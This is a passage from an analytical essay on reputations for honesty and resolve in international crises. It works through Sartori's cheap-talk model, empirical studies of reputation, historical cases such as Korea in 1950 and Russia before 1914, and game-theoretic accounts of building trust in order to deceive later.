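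The cutoff at 0.15 also implies a value for a reputation for honesty. A defender at the cutoff expects 0.5 × 0.15 − 0.1 = −0.025 from war and is indifferent between fighting and giving way. Having its messages ignored for two periods must therefore be about as bad as losing 0.025. We can use this figure to calculate a defender's average payoff from each course of action.

| Value of the issue to the defender | Say nothing and give way | Bluff | Threaten and fight |
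|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | −0.011 | −0.051 |
| 0.13 | 0 | 0.004 | −0.004 |
| 0.18 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.026 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.094 | 0.276 |

Only defenders with a middling stake are tempted to bluff. A defender with a stake of 0.05 doesn't care enough about the issue to risk its reputation for honesty. At 0.60, the defender would fight anyway, so its threat is honest. At 0.13, the issue is worth the risk of bluffing but not worth a war. At 0.18, the defender's payoff from war itself is −0.01, so it would back down if nobody had heard its threat, but once it has made the threat, it fights to protect its reputation.

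A defender that says nothing loses the issue but will still be believed later, so a state preserves its credibility on large issues by openly conceding small ones. A state that relied on a reputation for resolve would have to fight over the small issues too. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020), in *A Reputation for Honesty*, show the same advantage with a firm whose production costs vary. When customers trust it, supplying high quality earns the firm 1 in a low-cost period and −1 in a high-cost period. If three periods in four are low-cost, a firm that must always supply high quality to keep its customers averages 0.5. A firm known for honesty can announce low quality in the high-cost periods, lose the sale and get 0, which raises its average to 0.75.

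### Why believable threats do not always reduce war

A believable threat deters some challengers from attacking defenders that would have fought. But reputation also makes defenders fight for issues worth between 0.15 and 0.20, which they would otherwise give up. In Sartori's example, the two effects almost cancel out. Challengers attack 81 percent of the defenders that threaten, and 85 percent of all defenders are ready to fight, so war breaks out in about 69 percent of disputes. When challengers ignore threats, they attack 87 percent of defenders, and 80 percent of defenders are ready to fight, so war again breaks out in about 69 percent of disputes.

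Whether honest threats make war more or less likely depends on the military balance. Suppose the war cost is still 0.1, but the challenger would win 70 percent of wars and the punishment for bluffing is severe enough to stop it entirely. Without talk, defenders fight for issues worth more than 0.33, and war breaks out 61 percent of the time. With honest threats, 14 percent of challengers stay away instead of 8 percent, but defenders threaten and fight for any issue worth more than 0.21, and war breaks out 67 percent of the time.

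If the challenger would win only 30 percent of wars, the result reverses, and honest threats reduce the frequency of war from 67 to 61 percent. Reputation therefore helps keep the peace when the defender is stronger, but it commits a weaker defender to wars it would otherwise have avoided.

### Enough future, and enough witnesses

A punishment in the next two disputes deters a state only if it cares about those disputes. Suppose that the same state is the defender every time. With Sartori's figures, it expects about 0.221 from a dispute in which challengers listen to it and 0.205 from one in which they don't. Being listened to is therefore worth about 0.016 per dispute, so a defender ignored in two disputes loses at most 0.032. The loss in her example is about 0.025, which implies that the defender values each dispute at roughly 85 to 90 percent of the one before.

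Small changes in the defender's patience have large effects. If the defender values the next dispute at less than about 81 percent of the present one, a two-period punishment is too light to make any of its threats believable. Above about 88 percent, the same punishment deters all bluffing. A government that expects to lose office soon, or a state that is seldom on the defensive, would have to face a longer punishment for its threats to be believable.

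Challengers must also find out about the bluff. In Sartori's game, nobody learns of a bluff that works, because the challenger stays away and the defender never has to choose between fighting and giving way. In her example, challengers call 81 percent of bluffs, so most are exposed. But later challengers also have to hear what happened and agree on what it meant. If they heard about only half of the called bluffs, a two-period punishment could not sustain believable threats however patient the defender was, because the defender's expected loss from a called bluff would be halved. Similar gaps occur in markets. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) models a seller of refurbished phones who manages a trust score under censored feedback, and *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) finds that a long-lived player gains almost nothing from reputation if it can easily erase records of its past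 actions.

*Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (Jain, 2026) shows that a listener can discipline a sender by counting its messages, even if the listener never learns whether they were true. Suppose both sides know that about 30 of a defender's next 100 disputes will concern something vital to it. The challenger agrees to believe only 30 claims that a dispute is vital, so the defender has to choose when to make them. It will make them in the disputes that really are vital if being believed is worth more there. If being believed is worth the same in every dispute, the defender gains nothing by making the claim in the others.

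This works only if the sequence of disputes is long, the listener knows how often the claim should be true, and both sides accept strategies that are nearly, but not exactly, the best available. Jain contrasts this with a study by Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos, which uses a stricter definition of equilibrium and finds that repetition without feedback does not help a sender whose preferences are the same whatever the truth is. A listener that receives thousands of routine messages could ration them in this way, but an adversary could hardly do the same with states' threats, because states have few serious crises with each other.

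### Equilibria in which nobody listens

Repetition does not remove the babbling equilibrium, because a defender that every challenger ignores has no good name to protect.

Fudenberg and colleagues found a less obvious way for reputation to fail, even when the firm is patient. In their model, each customer sees whether the firm kept its word in the past, and there is some chance that the firm is of an honest type that always does. If customers believe that only a dishonest firm would announce high quality, an honest firm always announces low quality for fear of looking dishonest. It keeps its word but sells nothing, and its perfect record doesn't help because it never promises high quality.

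A little uncertainty about what the firm can do removes this trap. Suppose there is a small chance in each period that the firm can supply only high quality, perhaps because an inspector is on the premises. An honest firm must then sometimes announce high quality, so the announcement doesn't prove dishonesty. Each time the firm keeps its word to a sceptical customer, later customers trust it more, and this can happen only a limited number of times before they believe it. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that a patient firm then does nearly as well in every equilibrium as it would if it could commit in advance.

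The equivalent in a crisis would be a state whose rivals know that it sometimes has no choice but to fight. Such a state could make a threat without the threat itself counting against it. But the proof relies on the possibility of a type that never lies. In Sartori's model, every defender would lie if lying helped it, so the model does not rule out an equilibrium without communication.

Another problem arises if the two sides can renegotiate the punishment. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, examine the rule "fool me once, shame on you; fool me twice, shame on me", under which a listener who catches a lie never listens again. Their main example is a minister who depends on a senior official for information. If the minister stops listening, both suffer, because the minister has to decide without that information and the official loses all influence. Both would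 therefore prefer to start again after a lie, and an official who foresees this has less to fear from lying.

They prove that no agreement that survives such second thoughts can give the listener anything close to its best possible outcome. The listener has to compromise. For instance, the official tells the truth, and the minister chooses a decision somewhat closer to what the official wants. A challenger in the same position would have to take less than everything whenever the defender admitted that it would not fight.

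The objection is weaker against Sartori's example than against the minister. With her figures, a challenger expects about 0.21 from a dispute with a defender in good standing and 0.23 from one with a discredited defender, which is less ready to fight. The challenger therefore has no reason to restore the defender's credibility. Pairing is also random, so a liar's next challenger is probably not the one it lied to. The objection is stronger where two parties depend on each other's information and have no other source.

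### When the private fact lasts

Sartori assumes that a state's stake in one dispute is unrelated to its stake in the next. A concession today is therefore no evidence of weakness tomorrow, and a state loses little by conceding honestly. In reality, a state that gives up one former colony may also care little about the next. Argentina expected little resistance over the Falkland Islands because it thought Britain had only a slight interest in them. That inference was not foolish, although it proved wrong when Britain fought.

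Suppose that every concession, with or without a bluff, also invites later challenges that lower the defender's payoff by 0.02, and that the other figures in the example stay the same. Defenders would then start to bluff at 0.09 instead of 0.11 and to fight at 0.11 instead of 0.15. Because admitting weak resolve is now worse for defenders, fewer of them do it, while more make threats and more go to war over things they hardly want.

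*International Reputation with Changing Resolve* (Sartori 2016), an unpublished working paper, studies two successive disputes in which a defender's resolve may partly carry over. In the first, the challenger can make a low offer that only an irresolute defender would accept. Accepting it reveals the lack of resolve and harms the defender in the second dispute, so the challenger has to improve the offer to compensate. If resolve hardly carries over, the first dispute is no guide to the second. If it carries over almost completely, the compensation becomes more than the challenger is willing to offer, and irresolute defenders do not reveal themselves. Reputations for resolve therefore form most readily when resolve carries over to a moderate degree. *Reputations and Change in International Relations* (Baser 2024) extends the question to long-run reputations when an audience cannot observe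 changes in resolve.

Military capability changes more slowly than most things that affect a state's willingness to fight. Sartori cites the unknown part of that capability as an example of a trait that often persists from one dispute to the next. An army's public support may collapse within a month, but its training, equipment and secret weapons usually change more slowly.

A record of honesty is harder to build on claims about strength than on claims about resolve, because there are few occasions to check them. If a defender backs down after saying it would fight, it has plainly said something false, but if it said only that it would win, it may have told the truth about its army and not cared enough about the issue to fight. A weak state can therefore keep a false claim of strength from being exposed by backing down and saying that the matter was not worth a war.

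Fighting is a real test, but a noisy one. Suppose a defender says that it would win seven wars in ten, and challengers think it just as likely that its true chance is four in ten. If it then fights and loses, the chance that it lied rises only from 50 to 67 percent:

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3) = 0.67.

If it wins, the chance that it lied falls to 36 percent. Observers would learn more from the course of the fighting than from the result alone, but by then they would know a good deal about the army itself and have less need to trust its government's claims about it.

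The listener's own choices also determine what it learns. A challenger that believes a boast and stays away learns nothing about whether it was true. *The Confidence Game* (2026), which studies when people should delegate tasks to an AI system that reports its own confidence, points out that in most reputation models the receiver instead learns about the sender whatever the receiver does. The paper also treats honesty and ability as separate parts of the sender's type. Both matter in a crisis, since a defender that overstates its strength may be lying or may have misjudged its own army, and challengers may not be able to tell which.

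A record of honesty can still support claims about strength if something other than the crisis reveals the truth, such as later inspections or a defector's testimony. A state that announced 300 tanks and turned out to have 300 would deserve more trust when it announced something else. But Sartori's mechanism, in which the crisis itself exposes the lie, works much better for claims about willingness to fight than for claims about strength.

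### The country's record or the leader's

Sartori treats each state as a single actor with a long memory, but governments change. In *Honest Threats*, Guisinger and Smith (2002) ask whether a reputation for honesty belongs to the country or to the leader who made the threat. Like Sartori, they argue that leaders keep their word because they expect to gain from being believed in later crises. They contrast this with the older view that credibility rests on a reputation for resolve, power or strength.

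Citizens have an incentive to remove a leader whom other states have caught bluffing if those states attach the record to the leader, because foreign governments will then listen to a successor. If they attach it to the country, a new leader inherits it. Dismissing the bluffer would not restore the country's credibility, so citizens have no reason to do it on that account. A liar who can return under a new name also escapes a bad record, but here the citizens escape it and the liar loses office.

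In Sartori's example, having its claims ignored in two disputes harms the country by about 0.03, so citizens who care only about that harm would replace the leader if doing so harmed them less. Losing office may be far worse for the leader. Bluffing stops entirely in the example once exposure harms the decision-maker by more than about 0.033. Leaders whom citizens can easily remove therefore have more reason to be honest, and Guisinger and Smith conclude that diplomacy is more effective when leaders are accountable at home.

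That conclusion depends on foreign governments judging a new leader separately from their predecessor. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth tested whether people do this in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, using two survey experiments. One described a dispute between countries A and B, and the other a detailed conflict between the United States and Iran. Both varied whether the country had stood firm or backed down in the past, and whether the same leader had been in charge then. Respondents drew strong conclusions from past behaviour even when a different leader had been in charge. The effect was about 50% larger when the leader was the same, and this difference was greater for leaders with more influence over foreign policy.

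These experiments were about resolve, and the respondents were not diplomats. If a record for honesty worked the same way, replacing the leader would erase only about a third of the damage from a called bluff. Citizens would gain less by removing the bluffer than they do in Guisinger and Smith's case of purely personal records, and other states would still trust the country less because of what the old leader said. *Domestic Sources of International Reputation* reports that scholars increasingly agree that reputations attach to both states and leaders, which suggests that most real cases lie between the two that Guisinger and Smith compare.

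### Whether voters have to punish bluffers

When Sartori published her article, the leading explanation of believable threats was Fearon's 1994 argument that leaders who publicly threaten force and then back down are punished politically at home. He called this punishment *audience costs*. Such a threat convinces an adversary because a leader who did not mean it would be afraid to make it. Many scholars concluded that democracies can make more believable threats than dictatorships, since dictators have more control over whether they stay in power.

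Some threats in Sartori's model are believable even though it contains no domestic audience. She concludes that audience costs are unnecessary for signalling between states, and that military strength is not the only way to build credibility. This leaves open whether voters punish bluffers and, if so, whether theirs adds to the punishment foreign governments impose.

Audience costs arise only if citizens know about the threat, so a private warning should carry little weight. In Sartori's theory, it is enough for other governments to know, so a private warning can be believable, and so can a warning from a dictator. But a sender has much less to lose by lying if only the recipient ever learns of the bluff, because later challengers will go on believing the sender.

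Audience-cost theory also has to explain why citizens would punish a leader for avoiding a war, when backing down may well be the best option left after a called bluff. Guisinger and Smith answer that removing the bluffer restores the country's credibility. This makes the domestic punishment a consequence of the foreign one, which partly reconciles Sartori with her opponents. Slantchev (2004), in *The Watchful Eye*, instead links audience costs to citizens' ability to punish leaders for policies they would have rejected if they had known as much as the leader did. Citizens learn about the quality of a policy from the leader and the opposition, who may mislead them for political reasons, and from the media, which may be inaccurate or biased.

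The evidence on citizens' motives fits Slantchev's answer better. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* describes research with Nicholas Sambanis that found domestic audiences care more about whether a leader seems competent than about how well the leader manages the nation's reputation. Voters may still remove a leader whose bluff fails, because a failed bluff looks incompetent. But they may also forgive a bluff that seemed sensible at the time, or punish a leader who honestly carried out a foolish threat. Fear of such voters gives a leader a reason to avoid failure, but not always a reason to tell the truth.

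## Reputations for honesty and for resolve in the historical record

In Sartori's model, a state that gives up a small issue without threatening to fight over it keeps its reputation for honesty, so other states still believe its threats. Cold War strategists expected the opposite. Thomas Schelling, an economist whose work shaped American thinking about deterrence, argued that failing to resist Soviet probes anywhere would invite bolder ones elsewhere.

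The same conduct can affect a reputation for honesty and a reputation for resolve differently.

| What a state does | Reputation for honesty | Reputation for resolve |
|---|---|---|
| Threatens, then fights | Better | Better |
| Threatens, then gives way | Worse | Worse |
| Gives way without having threatened | Unharmed | Worse |
| Says it will not fight, then fights | Worse | Better |

When a state backs down after making a threat, it damages its reputations for both honesty and resolve, so these cases cannot show which reputation other states care about. Cases in which a state concedes without having made a threat are a better test. Other states will still believe its next threat if they care about honesty, but will doubt it if they care about resolve.

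A reputation for honesty should also carry over to a wider range of disputes than a reputation for resolve. A state may care little about a distant colony and a great deal about its own border, so backing down over the colony is weak evidence that it would back down over the border. But in Sartori's model, challengers distrust a state that was caught bluffing, whatever the next dispute is about.

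A successful bluff doesn't damage a state's reputation for honesty or resolve, because nobody recognises it. Challengers call most bluffs in Sartori's example, but if threats deterred 80 percent of challengers, only one bluff in five would be exposed. A researcher would count the rest as honest threats, or miss them if no recorded dispute followed. A state with a clean record may therefore be honest or lucky, and only government documents showing that it had planned to give way could settle which.

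### China's warnings over Korea

After winning the mainland in 1949, China's Communist government announced that it would take Taiwan and massed troops on the opposite coast. On 27 June 1950, two days after North Korea invaded the South, President Truman ordered the US Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait. China's premier, Zhou Enlai, declared the next day that China would still liberate Taiwan, but it did not invade.

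On 3 October, Zhou told the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, that China would intervene if American troops crossed into North Korea. American officials thought he was bluffing. American troops crossed within days, and Chinese forces entered Korea later that month. In *Deterrence by Diplomacy*, Sartori uses the episode as her main case of failed diplomacy. She argues that China's unfulfilled threats over Taiwan had damaged its reputation for honesty, so the Americans ignored a true warning.

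The Americans had other reasons for doubt. Truman thought Panikkar too friendly to the Chinese Communists and suspected that Zhou was trying to influence a coming United Nations vote on Korea. China was also hiding its troops, as Slantchev stresses. On 12 October, the CIA advised that the best moment for China to intervene had passed. Three days later, the American commander, General Douglas MacArthur, told Truman that any Chinese army that marched south would be slaughtered. The CIA and MacArthur were judging the current military position rather than China's past conduct.

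Even without these other reasons, the case could not separate honesty from resolve, because China had threatened and then held back, which could reflect a lack of either. It is also doubtful that China had bluffed over Taiwan. Its army could not cross the strait against the Seventh Fleet, so its failure to invade may have reflected a lack of ships more than dishonesty or weak resolve. Korea lay just across a river, so anyone who asked why China had not attacked Taiwan had good reason to take the warning about Korea more seriously.

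### Russia's retreats before 1914

Russia's case is closer to a test of a quiet concession. When Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia in October 1908, Russia supported Serbia's protests and called for an international conference, but did not clearly threaten war. In March 1909, Germany demanded that Russia accept the annexation. Russia's army had not recovered from its defeat by Japan, and the government gave way at once. In November 1912, Austria-Hungary refused to let Serbia have the Adriatic port it wanted. Russia kept several hundred thousand conscripts in the army past their release date, but told Serbia that it would not fight for the port.

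Russia had therefore retreated twice without clearly breaking its word. If Germany had been judging Russia's honesty, it should have believed the warning of July 1914. It expected bluster instead, so it seems to have been judging Russia's resolve. Russian ministers came to the same conclusion. On 24 July, Foreign Minister Sergei Sazonov told his colleagues that Germany had taken Russia's earlier concessions for weakness and that another concession would only encourage it.

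German calculations about Russia's army are another possible explanation. Jagow, who predicted the bluster, argued in the same letter that Russia was not ready for war but would be in a few years. That estimate of Russia's current strength does not depend on Russia's conduct in 1909. He also wrote three days before the Russian warning, so his letter shows what he expected of Russia but cannot show how he judged the warning.

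Russia's earlier conduct could also count as bluffing. Russia had encouraged Serbia for months in 1908 and 1909, and in 1912 it had kept extra troops under arms. Austria-Hungary could reasonably have taken either as a threat. If it did, a damaged reputation for honesty would also explain the disbelief of 1914. Diplomats often leave their threats vague on purpose, so it is hard to tell afterwards whether a state that gave way had bluffed.

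### Why sceptics think past conduct matters little

Mercer, in *Reputation and international politics* (1996), studied a series of crises before the First World War and concluded that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for. He draws on social psychology to argue that people tend to explain conduct they dislike by the other side's character, and conduct they like by its circumstances. When an adversary stands firm, observers dislike it and conclude that the adversary is resolute. When it backs down, they are pleased and assume that it had no choice this time. An adversary can therefore earn a reputation for resolve but can hardly earn one for lacking it. The pattern reverses for allies, because observers dislike it when an ally backs down.

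On this account, Germany would have attributed Russia's retreat in 1909 to the war with Japan and would not have assumed that Russia would retreat again. Mercer wrote about resolve, but his psychological argument would also weaken Sartori's mechanism. A challenger that calls a bluff gets what it wanted. If it then attributes the bluff to the defender's circumstances, it has no particular reason to distrust the defender's next threat.

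The political scientist Daryl Press reaches a similar conclusion in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), where he argues that leaders judge a threat by current power and interests. *Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo 2015) reports that Press examined Europe in the 1930s and American–Soviet relations in the Cold War, and found no evidence that Nazi leaders or American policy-makers predicted an opponent's behaviour from its record of backing down.

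One famous remark seems to contradict him. In August 1939, Hitler told his generals that his enemies were little worms and that he had seen them at Munich, where Britain and France had given way over Czechoslovakia a year earlier. But in the same speech he argued that neither country had the means to help Poland. It is hard to know whether their conduct at Munich or their lack of means mattered more to him, or whether he chose the insult to reassure his audience.

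Leaders worry about their own reputations. Renshon and colleagues cite a 1977 study by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found "massive evidence" that leaders think others draw conclusions from their conduct, but "little evidence" that leaders judge an opponent's resolve from the opponent's conduct. Sazonov's speech is evidence of this worry, but it does not show that German leaders had drawn the conclusion he feared.

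### What a study of crises can miss

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo reply that the critics have looked for the effects of reputation in the wrong place. Press treats past behaviour and interests as competing explanations, but governments learn about a rival's interests partly from its past behaviour. An official who concluded from an old crisis that a rival cares little about its colonies may later mention only the lack of interest, not the crisis.

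Officials in a crisis also concentrate on what is new, such as troop movements or the latest diplomatic note, because they have already taken the rival's record into account. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, inferred from Britain's conduct over Suez in 1956 and over Rhodesia that it would not respond with force. Argentine officials did not discuss these precedents once the crisis had begun, so a historian who read only the papers written between the invasion and the arrival of the British fleet would find no direct sign that reputation had mattered.

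The critics' method also leaves out the disputes that reputation prevented. If a state is known to stand firm, some rivals never challenge it, so there is no crisis to study. Those that do have already decided that its reputation is not enough to stop them.

This is a good reason not to treat the absence of reputation from the documents as proof that it is irrelevant. But it also makes the theory hard to refute from documents, since both sides now expect them not to mention reputation. Counting how often states face new challenges is one way to avoid this problem.

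### How often states are challenged after backing down

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used a dataset of 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats to wars. For each pair of states in each year, they examined whether one started a dispute with the other. They gave a state a bad reputation if it had yielded in a dispute without using force, and a good one if it had used force and won. Each reputation score starts at 1 in the year after the dispute and falls by 0.1 a year until it reaches zero. They controlled for the two states' strength, alliances and political systems, the distance between them, and how many disputes the potential target had recently been in.

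| Comparison | Difference in the chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, compared with not in ten years | More than twice as high |
| The same, leaving out the state it yielded to | About 60% higher |
| Yielded over territory last year (new territorial challenges only) | More than 15 times as high |
| No military victory in ten years, compared with one last year | 50% higher |

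The second row covers states that had only watched the earlier retreat. They too were more likely to challenge a state that had yielded, though less so than the state that had gained from the retreat. Retreats in other kinds of dispute had a much smaller and statistically insignificant effect on territorial challenges. Reputations therefore spread beyond the original dispute, but less freely than Schelling supposed.

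Sartori's working paper on changing resolve helps explain why reputations form more easily when the same two states meet repeatedly. A challenger that expects to face the same defender again can use what it learns now, so it is more willing to risk a confrontation that tests the defender. If the next challenger will be a different state, only the defender gains from a good reputation, so such tests are less likely.

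The paper also casts doubt on fighting in one place to impress a rival in another. If a much larger dispute lies ahead, a reputation for resolve becomes so valuable that even an irresolute state may fight to get one, and fighting therefore reveals little about resolve. Sartori suggests that American conduct in Korea was unlikely to establish such a reputation, insofar as American leaders were already anticipating crises in Europe. An existing reputation can still matter if the larger dispute comes as a surprise.

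Pfundstein Chamberlain, in *Doubling Down on Reputation* (War on the Rocks, 2016), objects that Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo did not measure reputation. They define it as other states' perception of a state's willingness to risk war, but they recorded whether the state had won or lost. In her view, they have shown only that states that are good at winning disputes fight less often afterwards.

This objection is strongest against the measure of military victory, since winning may make a state look strong as well as resolute, as Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo acknowledge. It is weaker against the measure of yielding, which excludes states that used force. A hidden weakness could still explain both the retreat and the later challenges. But yielding still predicted new challenges when they compared each pair of states only with itself over time, so a weakness that never changed could not be the whole explanation.

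Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's measure also counts a state that threatened and then yielded the same as one that yielded without a threat. They interpret the results as evidence about resolve, but some of the added risk may fall on states that had been caught bluffing. The dataset records whether a state threatened or displayed force, so a researcher could compare the two groups. If later challengers treated them alike, it would be hard to argue that a reputation for honesty has any effect beyond that of a reputation for resolve.

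### Evidence about kept and broken threats

There is less evidence on reputations for honesty than on reputations for resolve. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020), a review of newer books, finds growing agreement that reputation matters, but criticises the field for neglecting kinds of reputation other than resolve.

Sartori's statistical tests are the main exception. In *Deterrence by Diplomacy*, she examines how a defender's reputation for honesty affects whether other states start disputes with it, whether it tries to deter them, and whether disputes escalate. She finds that an honest record makes diplomacy more effective. Since a state whose bluff is called also backs down, comparing states that bluffed with states that gave way without making a threat would best support her theory.

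Between 1971 and 2000, states that the United States threatened with economic sanctions were significantly less likely to give in if it had recently backed down from another such threat. This shows that backing down from a threat weakens later threats, even those against other states. It doesn't show whether the new target thought the United States was dishonest or merely reluctant to impose sanctions.

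Alliances are a purer test of whether a country keeps its word. Writing in War on the Rocks, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite research showing that countries which honour alliance commitments attract more partners and get better terms. But a reputation for loyalty to allies may do less to convince adversaries, who would usually prefer a threat to be false, than allies, who have reason to want a promise of help to be true.

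Pfundstein Chamberlain found that a state's threats can fail even when it has a record of carrying them out. She studied American compellent threats, which demand that a target change its behaviour, in crises from 1945 to 2007. The United States always carried out these threats when the target refused, yet after the Cold War more of them failed than succeeded. She argues that before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Saddam Hussein believed the United States would attack and chose to resist anyway.

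Her explanation is that a state can be willing to start a war but not to suffer or inflict heavy losses in it. The United States can carry out air strikes with relatively few losses, so following through on a threat to bomb is weak evidence that it would fight a long ground war. A reputation for honesty would not solve this problem, because the target could believe a truthful threat to attack and still expect to outlast the attacker.

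The failure of these threats does not mean that honesty is useless, since most threats in Sartori's example also fail even though challengers believe them. To find out whether honesty makes threats believable, a researcher has to look at what targets expected as well as what they did.

### Whether presidents' words change outcomes

Roseanne McManus tested the effect of statements more directly in *Fighting words* (2014). She measured how strongly US presidents expressed resolve in their statements during militarised disputes. The more strongly they expressed it, the more likely the United States was to prevail. She describes the effect as substantial and robust.

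This is evidence that strong words and success go together, but presidents choose when to use strong words. They may speak most firmly when they care most about the issue or already expect to win, and either could make success more likely regardless of what they say. The statements were also public, and a president who backed down might have suffered for it at home, so they were not clearly cheap talk. The study also did not compare presidents with good and bad records of honesty.

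McManus, in *Statements of resolve* (2017), argues that such statements work better when an adversary thinks the leader can follow through, which depends on military strength and on political conditions at home. This partly supports Press, since adversaries seem to check a leader's words against present capabilities. But McManus also finds that the words themselves make a difference, which they would not if present capabilities settled everything.

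### Whether a new leader inherits the record

Studies disagree about whether a reputation for resolve survives a change of leader. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found no statistically distinguishable difference between cases where the leader who had backed down was still in office and cases where that leader had left. This suggests that a country's reputation for backing down persists after the leader is replaced.

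The survey experiments by Renshon and colleagues suggest that a reputation for resolve belongs partly to the country and partly to its leader. In the version with two unnamed countries, 1,804 Americans estimated how likely country A was to stand firm. The average estimate was 35 percent if A had backed down in the past and 80 percent if it had stood firm. When A's leader had complete control of foreign policy, a record of standing firm raised the estimate by 28 percentage points if a predecessor had earned it and by 51 points if the present leader had.

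Having the same leader added 16 points to the effect of past conduct when the leader had very little control, and about 24 when the leader had full control. In the more detailed version about Iran, the figures were 5 and 11 points. People who know more about a country may rely less on its leader's record, and real governments usually know much more than the respondents did.

Danielle Lupton finds in her dissertation, *Leaders, Perceptions, and Reputations for Resolve*, that leaders earn reputations for resolve mainly through their own statements and behaviour, and that these reputations are hard to change once formed. In an experiment in her later chapter, *How Contextual Factors Influence Leader-Specific Reputations*, people judged a new leader's resolve independently of what the predecessor had done.

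The findings may be compatible. Renshon and colleagues told their respondents nothing about the new leader's conduct, so the country's record was the best evidence available. Lupton's respondents could also consider what the new leader said and did. A country's record may therefore matter most in a leader's first months, before the leader has done much.

All of this evidence concerns resolve, not honesty. Lying may depend more on who leads a country than the country's interests do. If so, a new leader would escape more of the damage from a predecessor's lies than from a predecessor's lack of resolve. But if foreign governments blame the ministries and advisers who stay on, the new leader would inherit the damage from the lies.

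Other governments may also suspect that a break with the past is a tactic. When the Soviet leadership began to discredit Stalin after his death, American officials wondered whether it was doing so to gain respectability abroad.

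## Honest records built in order to deceive later

If a record of honesty makes a sender believable, a sender that plans to deceive has a reason to build one first.

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studies a receiver who must decide whether to trust a sender without knowing the sender's motives. The sender may be a friend, who wants the receiver to get things right, or an enemy, who wants the receiver to get them wrong. Because the receiver can judge the sender only by conduct, both kinds of sender gain by giving accurate and valuable information for a while. This allows friends to have long partnerships without binding contracts. An enemy builds the same reputation in order to deceive the receiver when the stakes are high enough.

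### A small truth today and a large lie tomorrow

Suppose a government gets two reports from an informant in a rival's army, one today and one tomorrow. Each report names a position that the informant says is undefended. Today's position is worth 1 and tomorrow's is worth 5. If the government attacks and the report is true, it gains the position's value. If the report is false, the government loses that much in an ambush and its rival gains the same amount. If the government ignores the report, nothing changes.

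A friendly informant always tells the truth. An enemy informant works for the rival and values a gain tomorrow 90% as much as the same gain today. For simplicity, we assume an enemy loses nothing by telling the truth.

If the government believes its informant until it catches a lie, an enemy who lies today gains 1 but won't be believed again without returning under another name. An enemy who tells the truth today can still lie tomorrow, which is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 now. The enemy therefore tells the truth today, just as a friend would, so finding today's report accurate doesn't help the government tell which one it is dealing with.

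An enemy would also wait if tomorrow's stake were above 1/0.9, or about 1.11. If both positions were worth 1, the enemy would lie at once, because a lie tomorrow would be worth only 0.9. A small test therefore exposes an enemy only if the enemy expects no larger opportunity afterwards.

### When the receiver expects the lie

Understanding the scheme does not always protect the government. Suppose 30 of every 100 informants are enemies, and all 30 will tell the truth today and lie tomorrow. The government knows this and expects three attacks in ten to end in an ambush, but it still does better to attack tomorrow, because it gains 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 on average.

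The outcome changes if 60 of every 100 informants are enemies. If every enemy told the truth today, tomorrow's report would probably be false, and the government would ignore it. An enemy would then gain nothing by waiting and would do better to lie today. But if every enemy lied today, only friends would have a clean record tomorrow. The government would completely trust anyone with a clean record, so an enemy would gain by waiting.

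In equilibrium, 20 of the 60 enemies lie today and 40 wait. Tomorrow, the informants with a clean record are 40 friends and 40 enemies, so the government does equally well by attacking or staying put. It attacks with probability 2/9. An enemy who waits therefore expects to earn 4.5 × 2/9 = 1, the same as it would earn by lying today.

The government's caution greatly reduces what an enemy gains from the large lie. It also leads some enemies to expose themselves early, so an accurate report today raises the chance that the informant is a friend from 40 to 50 percent. But the government also ignores a friend's true report about the larger position seven times in nine.

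Sobel's enemy benefits from its reputation for honesty only when it eventually lies. A sender like the defender in Sartori's model, by contrast, stays honest because there is always another crisis in which it benefits from having its true statements believed.

Even in an endless series of crises, a sender can still lie when the stakes are high enough. Suppose it gains 0.2 from each later crisis in which others believe it, and values each crisis at 0.9 of the one before. Its reputation is then worth 0.2 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.8, so it will pass up a lie worth 1 but tell one worth 5. It would stay honest at a stake of 5 only if its reputation gained it at least 0.56 per crisis. Such a sender may have told the truth a hundred times with no plan to deceive, so a receiver that looks only for secret enemies will miss it.

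### People trust a clean record too much

During the Second World War, German counter-intelligence took control of radio transmitters belonging to the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network. The Germans kept transmitting to Moscow, at first sending accurate, important information. Ettinger and Jehiel (2020), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, suggest that the Germans wanted to keep Moscow's trust until a lie could do serious damage. The scheme did not quite succeed. According to the paper's 2016 version, the network's captured leader, Leopold Trepper, pretended to cooperate and managed to warn Moscow.

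Their experiment reproduced the problem over 20 rounds. In each round, the sender saw whether a secret number was 0 or 1 and told the receiver which it was, truthfully or not. The receiver chose any number from 0 to 1, earning more the closer it was to the secret number, and then learned the truth. The fifth round counted five times as much as any other. One sender in five was a computer that always told the truth. The others were people who earned more the further the receiver's number was from the secret number. Receivers knew only that the human senders lied half the time on average.

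About 28 percent of the human senders told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth. In equilibrium, only about 14 percent would do so, because receivers would stop trusting a clean record if the tactic became common. In the experiment, the tactic earned senders more than the alternatives because receivers trusted too much. Of every 100 senders, about 22 would have been people who used this tactic and 20 would have been truthful computers. Unless many people told the truth in all five rounds, a clean record was little reason to trust a sender's message in the fifth round, which mattered most.

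Ettinger and Jehiel can account for most of the results by assuming that three quarters of the participants reasoned crudely. A crude receiver thinks that every human sender lies at random half of the time, so a human would tell the truth four rounds in a row only one time in 16. After four truths, this receiver estimates a 20 percent chance that the sender is human and a 10 percent chance of a lie in the fifth round. The calculation is correct if lies are random, but a strategic sender chooses when to lie.

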